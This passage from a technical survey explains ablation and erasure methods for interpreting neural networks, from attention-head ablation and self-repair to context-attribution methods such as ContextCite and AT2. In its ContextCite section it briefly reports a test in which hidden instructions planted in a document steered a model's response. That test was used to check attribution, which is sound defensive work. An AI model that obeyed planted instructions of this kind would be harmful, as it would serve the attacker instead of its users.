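| added sentence, one label only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| changed small words, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| changed small words, one label only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Beam search had a clear lead only when one label had an added sentence as a clue and the other had none. Deleting the clue then produces the kind of text that the model learned to give the other label, so the text is familiar to the model and the erasure is informative. When both labels have clues, deleting one leaves a text with no clue, which the model never saw in training. The best method by the erasure scores was therefore only about as good as LIME at finding what the model was known to use. Planted clues are also limited because, as Madsen,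 Meade and colleagues point out, a model may behave very differently on texts with such obvious clues than on ordinary ones.

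## Ablating hidden units and attention heads in transformers (2019 to 2026)

The choice of replacement matters at least as much inside a network as in the input. A researcher can delete a word from a sentence, but a hidden unit always has some value, so ablating it means replacing that value with another.

### Heads, neurons, directions and layers

A transformer keeps one hidden state for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's state separately. Every component adds its output to the hidden state, which *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes as a main channel that all components read from and write to. An MLP has thousands of neurons,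 and each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation.

Researchers can ablate a whole layer, one head or one neuron. They can also ablate a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in a hidden state and may correspond to a property such as tense.

Many attention heads can be removed with little loss of performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, credits Michel and colleagues with showing this for BERT in 2019. It also describes a six-layer translation model in which only 17 of the 48 heads substantially lowered translation quality when ablated one at a time. But ablation can understate a head's importance if other components compensate for its absence, or overstate it if the value that replaces the head's output itself disrupts the model.

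### Four common replacements

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that this is the same as removing the component from the network, because component outputs are added together. Mean ablation replaces the output with a constant, its average over a collection of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text, picked at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a text that differs from the original only in the detail under study.

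Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A matched prompt might change only the names. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain a network's internal workings, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual replacements, taken from matched prompts, because the component would have these values on a real input. They add that the choice of matched prompt partly defines the task. If the matched prompt contains a random name, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

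In an invented example, a model chooses between Mary and John, and the two answers are equally common. One hidden unit has the value 10 whenever the answer is Mary and 6 whenever it is John. Later layers subtract 8 from this value and add the result to Mary's lead over John. The lead is measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The rest of the network adds 1 to Mary's lead when the answer is Mary and subtracts 1 when it is John. The correct name therefore leads by 3 in both cases, and the unit contributes 2 of the 3.

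| Replacement | Correct name's lead when the answer is Mary | Correct name's lead when the answer is John |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| zero (0) | −7 | 9 |
| mean (8) | 1 | 1 |
| resample (10 or 6) | 3 or −1 | 3 or −1 |
| counterfactual (the other name's value) | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation makes the unit look crucial for Mary and harmful for John, although it supports both equally. Mean ablation removes the 2 that the unit supplied. Using the counterfactual value removes 4, because it takes away 2 of support for the correct name and adds 2 for the wrong one. Resampling has no effect half of the time and removes 4 the other half.

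### Deletion and spoofing

The zero in this example removes information, but it also acts as overwhelming evidence for John in later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing can make the model process a text as if it were a different one, or produce contradictory hidden values that never occurred together in training. A researcher who wants to know how much a task depends on a component is interested only in deletion.

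A replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes everything that the component carried about it. If two such replacements do different amounts of damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore use the constant that harms the model least, and call this optimal ablation. For a constant a, let

gap(a) = average over texts x of L(output for x with the component set to a, original output for x)

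where L is a loss that grows as the two outputs move apart. The optimal constant a* is the value of a with the smallest gap.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a gap smaller than gap(a*). To prove this, suppose a method draws its replacement at random, independently of the text. The texts in the runs where it draws the value a are still a fair sample of all texts, so the average loss in those runs is gap(a). The method's overall gap is the average of these values over all possible draws. Since none of them is below gap(a*), their average can't be either. Zero and mean ablation are the special case in which every draw gives the same value.

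If L is the squared change in the lead, the invented unit has a gap of 68 with zero ablation, 8 with resampling and 4 with the mean. The mean is the optimal constant here because the later layers only add and subtract. Real layers do more than that, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. The learned constants resemble the learned baseline in Differentiable Masking, but each component has its own.

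They compared the replacements on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using indirect object identification.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the apparent damage from zero ablation and two thirds of that from mean ablation. Of the methods compared, optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a sensible benchmark because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and so causes few contradictions. It doesn't provide a known correct answer, though, since a value taken from a prompt about other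 people can still pass wrong information to later layers.

The smallest gap can also be zero for a head that the model would fail without. This happens when the head has the same output on every prompt in a task, because that output is itself an optimal constant. Mean ablation over the same prompts also misses this dependence, but zero ablation could reveal it.

Li and Janson also tested circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can still perform a task when everything else is ablated. With circuits of 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Some of this advantage arises because only optimal ablation fits its constants to the task.

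Researchers had earlier worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under the other three replacements, an automatic search found smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older replacements penalise a good circuit for spoofing by the parts outside it. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the manual circuit was close to right.

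### Self-repair

Replacing an important component's output with even the best constant can make the component look unimportant, because later components may compensate for the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this by comparing two measures of importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the predicted token's logit. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute. The direct effect takes less compute to measure, since ablation needs a separate run for every component, but it leaves out everything a component does through later layers, as Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*.

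McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggested, because it might also disrupt later layers. They resampled each layer's output on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. In most layers, the damage was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the predicted token's logit than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. Such changes restored about 70% of the loss at the middle layers. Ablating a middle layer that directly added 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3.

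An earlier hypothesis was that dropout causes this, because it trains a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, since their model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

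If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

One cause is layer normalization. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the final hidden state by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the state smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the contributions of all the other components grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct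 effect was largest, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resampling and on all of them with zero ablation.

Another cause is that some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head adds. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron of this kind made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

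Self-repair was usually incomplete, so Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still separate important components from unimportant ones in most cases. They are more worried about components of borderline importance and narrow tasks where the repair may be complete.

### Backup heads and counterweights

In indirect object identification, one of those narrow tasks, three heads in GPT-2 small do most of the copying of the right name, and eight others are known as their backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that ablating all three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Leave-one-out misses "superb" and "wonderful" because of the same redundancy, but here some of the backups do little until the main heads are ablated.

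Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can be identical in every measurement made on them individually in the intact model, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, and score it by how much its effect grows. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, while ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. When they removed, instead of the main heads, other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the method was not merely finding heads that react to any disturbance.

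However, the researcher has to know the main heads already, and the evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across twelve further tests, the average rank correlation between the growth score and directly measured repair was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues added the selected heads to circuits in eight other models. The selected heads did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's own next-ranked heads of the same type in only five.

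In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that backup does not require a component to switch on when another fails, although the word suggests it. They asked four language models for verdicts on matched pairs of true and false statements. In Llama-3-8B, replacing one neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement cut the correct verdict's lead by 52.7%. The effect is much more concentrated than in the small networks from 2016, where it was spread evenly across hidden units. However, part of the drop comes from pushing the model towards the wrong verdict, as the counterfactual value does in the invented example.

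They describe any replacement value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / (opposite value − original value)

where m is the midpoint of the original and opposite values. The original value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the opposite value −1. For the invented unit when the answer is Mary, mean ablation is a dose of 0, counterfactual ablation −1 and zero ablation −4. When the answer is John, zero ablation is a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal that it was supposed to remove.

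Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of a later neuron or other direction to the verdict was close to a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

If the own part is 0.5 and γ is −1, the neuron opposes the verdict by 0.5 in the intact model and supports it by 0.5 at a dose of 0. An experiment that compared only these two points would seem to show a backup becoming active, but the neuron responds to the signal in the same way at every dose. Of the 81 directions the ablated neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these cases counterweights. On indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

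This changes the explanation of self-repair more than its consequences, since a single ablation understates importance either way. It also challenges Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism. The evidence is still narrow because it comes mostly from one-word verdicts and from directions that Ahmad and colleagues chose because they were linked to words about truth and falsity.

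*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one after another. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Blocking only the direct input from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' increased contribution, so they were probably responding to changes elsewhere in the network.

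Some correction also happens without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the hidden state when a model processes text normally. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. Such models can show some self-repair without a dedicated backup mechanism, because removing a layer's output also removes the next layer's correction to it. GPT-2 doesn't have this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

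### Erasing a property from the hidden states

Heads and neurons are convenient to ablate because the architecture defines them, but a property such as part of speech may be spread over many of them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased such properties from BERT's last hidden states and tested whether the model could still identify the words in a text. To erase a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label.

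Removing many directions could harm the model regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. If performance recovered, that would suggest that losing the property had caused the harm.

A linear classifier could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, how easily a classifier could find a property was unrelated to how much removing it affected BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions.

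Later tests have not confirmed that the damage is that large. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and then tried more selective ways of removing a property. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of all other hidden states to the average for that label. Each pair of numbers in the table shows BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing random directions. The intact model scored 94.1%.

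| Property | Original result (%) | Same method repeated (%) | Mean projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech, 12 labels | 61.9 / 89.7 | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| part of speech, 45 labels | 12.3 / 56.5 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 |
| grammatical relation, 41 labels | 7.1 / 12.3 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. This is unsurprising, since the method had removed over 700 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. Mean projection removed at most 45, and removing as many random directions had almost no effect. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results with somewhat smaller drops.

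BERT therefore uses grammatical information to identify words, but much less than the first results suggested. The damage also varied by part of speech. After mean projection for the 12-label version, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on determiners such as "the" but did not change on verbs. All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, so a property stored in a more complicated form could survive.

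### A unit's role and its meaning

An ablation that passes the relevant controls shows that a component affects a particular output, under a particular replacement, while the rest of the network is free to respond. It doesn't show what the component represents. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable, while some with patterns that people could not interpret were critical. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the late MLPs that lower the top token's logit may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the network's own calculations.

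Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer better units for this purpose. They are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, which researchers can label. But Mueller and colleagues found that these features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the concepts a model uses in a task, and that a method trained with examples of the concept did best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) returns to single neurons and tests circuits in Llama 3.1 with counterfactual replacements. A feature's label can also mislead if Patrawala and colleagues are right that the next layer may remove part of what the feature added.

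One neuron in Llama-3-8B played a different role in a true-or-false task from the one its weights suggested. Its weights lower the logits of "lie", "lies" and "lying", so a researcher who read only the weights might call it a truth neuron. Ahmad and colleagues found that it slightly opposed the correct verdict in the intact model. It began to support that verdict only after they had pushed the main neuron's signal far enough towards the opposite answer, so a researcher who relied only on ablation might call it a backup. Neither label describes which texts activate the neuron outside a true-or-false quiz.

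## Erasing parts of a prompt to explain a language model's response (2024 to 2026)

A chatbot that answers from search results or uploaded documents may receive thousands of words along with the user's question. Context attribution scores the parts of such a prompt, usually called sources, by their effect on the response. Sources can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes finding the text that caused a statement (contributive attribution) from finding text that supports it (corroborative attribution). If a model misreads a date and reports the wrong year, nothing in the prompt supports the error, but contributive attribution should identify the misread sentence.

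### Keeping the response fixed

A classifier has a few possible labels, but a language model can answer the same question in countless ways. If researchers generated a new response after every erasure, harmless changes of wording would be hard to separate from the effect of the erasure. They therefore keep the original response and calculate how probable it would have been without part of the prompt:

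log p(response | prompt) = sum over response tokens of log p(token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

The response is already written, so a single run of the model gives every term in the sum. If the sum falls by 0.69, the response is half as probable as before, and if it falls by 2.3, the response is a tenth as probable.

To explain one sentence of a response, researchers add up the scores of only that sentence's tokens and leave the earlier sentences in place. This can hide a source in the prompt when an earlier sentence already contains the same information. In the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence follows from the first, so erasing the birth date from the prompt may hardly change the second sentence's score.

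Many commercial models don't return their probabilities. For these models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) generates a new response from the shortened prompt and uses a separate model to judge whether the new response still implies the original statement.

### Two passages with the same fact

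In a hypothetical example, a user asks when a bridge opened, and a search returns three passages. Passages A and B give the year 1932, while passage C describes how the bridge was painted. The model responds, "The bridge opened in 1932."

| Passages kept | Probability of the response | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0 |
| only one of A and B | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| neither A nor B | 0.02 | 3.81 |

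Passage C makes no difference in any row. Leave-one-out gives A and B 0.02 each and C 0, although the response becomes 45 times less probable when both A and B are missing. If C had slightly influenced the wording, so that erasing it lowered the probability to 0.85, it would score 0.06 and rank first. Search results often repeat each other, so this situation is more common than a film review with exactly two words of praise.

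### How ContextCite works

ContextCite erases many sources at once, in random combinations:

1. Split the prompt's documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random set of sources to erase, giving each a probability of one half, and delete them.
3. Run the model and record the probability p of the original response.
4. Convert p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
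5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 times in total.
6. Fit a formula that predicts the log odds by adding a constant and one weight for each source that was kept. The weights are the scores.

The fitted formula is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model. For step 6, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. According to a known result about such regressions, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

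For the bridge, a fit to all eight combinations without the penalty gives A and B weights of 3.04 each and C a weight of 0. Half of the combinations that include A leave out B, and in those A makes a large difference. The same is true of B, so both passages get positive weights, but the formula can't represent that either one is enough. It predicts probabilities of 0.08 with neither passage, 0.64 with one and 0.97 with both, while the true values are 0.02, 0.88 and 0.90.

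Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. Suppose five passages gave the year, any one of them raised the log odds by 5.9, and further copies added nothing. A passage would then matter only when the other four were missing, which is one of their 16 possible combinations, so its weight in the linear formula would be about 0.37. Each passage's Shapley value would be 1.18, a fifth of the total.

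ContextCite is similar to LIME, but it weights all random combinations equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to those that resemble the full text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the weighting that estimates Shapley values, but it was worse at finding the most influential sources, especially with few runs.

They estimate that the method takes 32 times as long as generating the response. This is probably too high, because a model can process a finished response faster than it can write one token by token. The 32 runs can also be done in parallel, and the same runs are used for every sentence of the response.

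### The two usual scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the quality of the scores in two ways, which most later papers have adopted. The top-k log-probability drop is

log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without the k highest-scoring sources)

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, comes from research on tracing predictions back to training examples. Researchers draw new random combinations of sources and, for each one, compute the actual probability of the response and the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these probabilities and sums. It is 1 if the sums put the combinations in the same order as the probabilities and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

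Neither measure would detect the problem with the bridge. ContextCite and leave-one-out both rank A and B above C, so they have the same top-2 drop of 3.81. Both also have a perfect linear datamodeling score, because adding up either method's scores puts "neither", "one" and "both" in the right order. The linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation, so it isn't affected by the fact that one method gives each passage 3.04 and the other gives it 0.02.

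Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two kinds of question answering, with up to 1,000 examples of each. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning, for both Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. Attention did almost as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. Scores for single words predicted the effect of random erasures less well than scores for sentences, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

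A test with planted instructions is more independent because the cause of the response is known in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document that made the model give an undesirable response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. A single instruction with no duplicate is easy to identify by erasure, though it is a realistic attack.

Pruning the context to the highest-scoring sources and asking the question again made the answers more accurate on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes uses the right passages but gets the answer wrong because of distracting text nearby, which pruning removes. Pruning can't help if the model relied on the wrong passages, because the scores explain the first answer whether or not it was right.

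Deleting whole sentences leaves readable text, unlike the gibberish left by token-by-token pruning, but it can still change the meaning of the remaining sentences. For example, deleting the second sentence of "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

### Faster leave-one-out

Leave-one-out needs one run for the full prompt and one for each source. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways of reducing this cost:

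- **Caching:** In these language models, a token's hidden states depend only on the tokens before it. When the 50th of 100 sentences is erased, everything computed for the first 49 is still valid. Reusing it saves about half of the calculation in theory, and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Hierarchy:** Erase whole paragraphs first, keep the paragraphs with the highest scores, and then erase single sentences from this shortened text.
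- **Proxy models:** Use a smaller model from the same family to calculate the probability of the large model's response. The small model doesn't have to write the response itself.
- **Pruning by proxy:** Let the small model discard unimportant sources, then score the rest with the large one.

For a text of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, exact leave-one-out takes 101 full-length runs. If the hierarchical method keeps two paragraphs, it takes 11 full-length runs and 21 runs on a fifth of the text, for a total equivalent to about 15 full-length runs.

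For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The 70B model's scores for single sentences had a correlation of 0.94 with an 8B model's and 0.88 with a 1B model's. The fastest combinations were over 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and 30 times as fast as generating the response.

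Liu and colleagues judge each shortcut by whether it finds the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. This is the right test of an approximation, but it treats any improvement on leave-one-out as an error. Suppose the hierarchical method discarded passage B of the bridge example in its first stage. Passage A would then be the only source of the year in the shortened prompt, and its score would rise from 0.02 to 3.78. The new score would better reflect the importance of the fact, but it would count against the method.

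The high correlations may also depend on the dataset. Most passages in HotpotQA are distractors, and nearly any competent model will need the few that contain the answer. A small model is a riskier substitute when the large one can answer from its training alone, because the small one may still need a passage that contains the answer.

### A guarantee on the number of runs

Caching leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors, but the other shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove an accuracy guarantee for leave-one-out, under an assumption about the model.

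Their method treats erasure as gradual. Each token i has a weight wᵢ from 0 (fully present) to 1 (erased), and every attention head multiplies its attention to that token by 1 − wᵢ and then rescales the total. At wᵢ = 1 this is the same as deleting the token while the others keep their positions. The log-probability of the response becomes a smooth function φ(w), which can be written as a Taylor series:

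φ(w) = φ(0) + first-order terms + second-order terms + …

The first-order terms come from the gradient, which Feng and colleagues used to choose which words to delete. Erasing a token completely is a large change, so the gradient alone may be inaccurate. A prompt of n tokens also has n² second-order terms, most of which describe interactions between two different tokens, but leave-one-out needs only the n terms that pair a token with itself.

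Random numbers can isolate these terms. Suppose the first token's own second-order term is 3, and its interaction with the second token is 1. A simple version of the method gives each token a random sign, multiplies each of the first token's terms by the corresponding token's sign, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the first token's sign. This gives 3 + 1 = 4 when the two tokens have the same sign and 3 − 1 = 2 when they have opposite signs. The average is 3, because the interaction cancels out. One calculation, called a sketch, produces such an estimate for every token at once. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, which lets them also estimate the higher-order terms. They then calculate the exact leave-one-out value for the few tokens whose estimates vary the most.

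The assumption, called stability, is that the terms shrink quickly as their order rises. If ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared coefficients of order r, then for every B > 0

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Because the bound applies to all the coefficients together, only a few tokens can have large interactions. For a stable model, the number of calls needed to estimate every leave-one-out value with an error proportional to ε is at most a constant times

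√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The number of calls doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Ignoring the constant factor, it is about 15 for ε = 0.1 and 215 for ε = 0.01. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method using the same kind of call can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than one of ContextCite's runs because it computes derivatives of several orders. It also requires access to the model's weights.

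The experiment covers much less than the theorem. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a prompt with 12 short news items, one of which said that a new coating turns blue when heated, and asked for the color. They calculated the effect of that item exactly and used sketches for the other 11. The estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. But they measured this with the coating item always present, so the result doesn't show that the model is stable when that item is removed. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that testing all 12 items directly may be faster.

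The theorem is about how accurate the estimates are, not how well leave-one-out explains a response. Even a perfect estimate would give the two bridge passages 0.02 each.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Learning from past erasures can also reduce the number of model runs needed. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) start from the attention weights that a model already computes while writing. Simply averaging these weights over all heads is unreliable, because heads do different things. For a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances mentioned in the article, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

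Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head:

score of a source = sum over heads of θ × attention from the response to the source

The training data are 2,000 prompts, the model's responses to them, and 32 random erasures of each prompt. AT2 adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log odds of the response. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 explanations. Afterwards, each explanation takes less than half the time of one run.

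Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of summaries and questions. On both usual scores, it performed about as well as a surrogate fitted separately to each prompt with many erasures, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 was also good at finding which parts of a reasoning model's written thoughts influenced its final response. Pruning HotpotQA passages with AT2 improved answers more than pruning them with a surrogate fitted to 32 erasures.

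AT2 is much less prone to encoding, where the choice of tokens gives away the answer, than erasers trained together with a predictor. Its language model stays frozen, its training targets are measured effects of erasure, and its formula only adds up attention weights, which leaves little room for a code to develop. But the attention weights come from a run in which the response is being written, so AT2 has some of the hindsight that De Cao and colleagues' eraser has when that eraser reads upper layers. AT2 could also miss a source whose information reaches the response through other tokens, because the formula counts only direct attention.

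Unfamiliar inputs may be a bigger concern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always train AT2 by masking individual tokens, about half of them at a time, which leaves fragments unlike normal text. If such fragments disrupt language models as much as they disrupted the BERT classifiers in *Double Trouble*, AT2 partly learns to predict the disruption. The coefficients still worked when the sources were whole sentences, which suggests the effect is limited.

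*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning about images. The method records each head's average attention from each passage of the model's reasoning to each region of the image. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers for each pair of passage and region. An estimator learns to predict from these numbers the effect of blocking attention to the region. The estimator is trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often what people most want explained.

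### Explaining a closed model without querying it

AT2 needs the model's attention weights, which companies with closed models don't share. Rezaee and colleagues use only prompts and responses. They first train an energy-based model, a network that gives a low number, or energy, to pairs of texts that belong together and a high number to pairs that don't. Real prompts paired with the target model's responses should have low energy. Pairs that should have high energy include prompts with responses from people or other models, and parts of prompts and responses that come from different conversations.

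They then train a second network, the interpreter, to select sentences from the prompt by minimising

energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(remaining sentences, target) + λ × amount selected

The target is the response sentence being explained. The second term rewards the interpreter for including every relevant sentence in its selection, much like the complement predictor of Yu and colleagues. During training, the researchers can optionally query the language model with shortened prompts and use its new responses to update the energy model. After training, the interpreter needs no queries.

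On 500 artificial test cases, the energy model ranked the sentence that implied the response above a distractor on the same topic 95.4% of the time. The figure was 57.2% for a version trained only to recognise the target model's style, so the mismatched pairs matter a lot. For open-ended questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, five language models also rated the sentences, and the interpreter's first choice was among their top choices in 64% to 75% of cases. These comparisons measure plausibility, because one model's relevance ratings aren't evidence of which sentences another model used.

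Comparison with leave-one-out is more informative. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies from lists of facts, the interpreter's first choice was among the top sentences by leave-one-out 58.1% of the time. On a measure of agreement between whole rankings, where 1 is perfect, the interpreter scored 0.625, while a baseline that only looks for matching words in the prompt and the response scored 0.864. Word matching is hard to beat in this task because each sentence of the biography restates facts from the list, but the result gives little reason to think that the trained interpreter has learned something specific to Llama.

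The known failures of learned erasers could easily recur here. The interpreter receives the response before it selects anything, and the energy model assigns low energy to sentences that fit the response, whether or not the language model used them. If two sentences state the same fact and the language model relied on only one, both will probably have low energy. Training on partial prompts should at least make fragments familiar to the energy model. But without the optional queries, the training includes no information about how the language model responds to an erasure. Rezaee and colleagues therefore describe their method as observational, not causal.

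### Token-level methods and plain erasure

Several 2026 papers propose more elaborate scores for single tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines three quantities: how much attention leads from a token to the output, how sharply the output curves as the token's vector changes, and how far the output's probabilities move when the token is masked. The third is leave-one-out with a different measure of change, so HETA adds to plain erasure.

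To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant passage from a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They measured the share of importance given to marked words in the science passage minus the share given to the story. For a Llama model, HETA scored 5.10, compared with 3.78 for the next best method and −0.09 for ContextCite. The shares for each text are supposed to add up to 1, so no score defined this way could exceed 1, and the published figures must be on another scale. The nine rival methods don't include leave-one-out, so the results don't show how much the attention and curvature terms add to masking alone. Two language models also chose the marked words, so plausible explanations again score higher.

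Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, change the replacement instead. Rather than deleting a token, they average over every token that could have stood in its place:

score = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

This method is close to Kim and colleagues' input marginalization, but the language model itself supplies the probabilities of the alternatives. A model that only predicts forwards can do this by using Bayes' rule to account for how well each alternative fits the words that follow. Like input marginalization, the method has the weakness that a token can't get a high score if the rest of the prompt makes it almost certain, even if the response depends on it completely.

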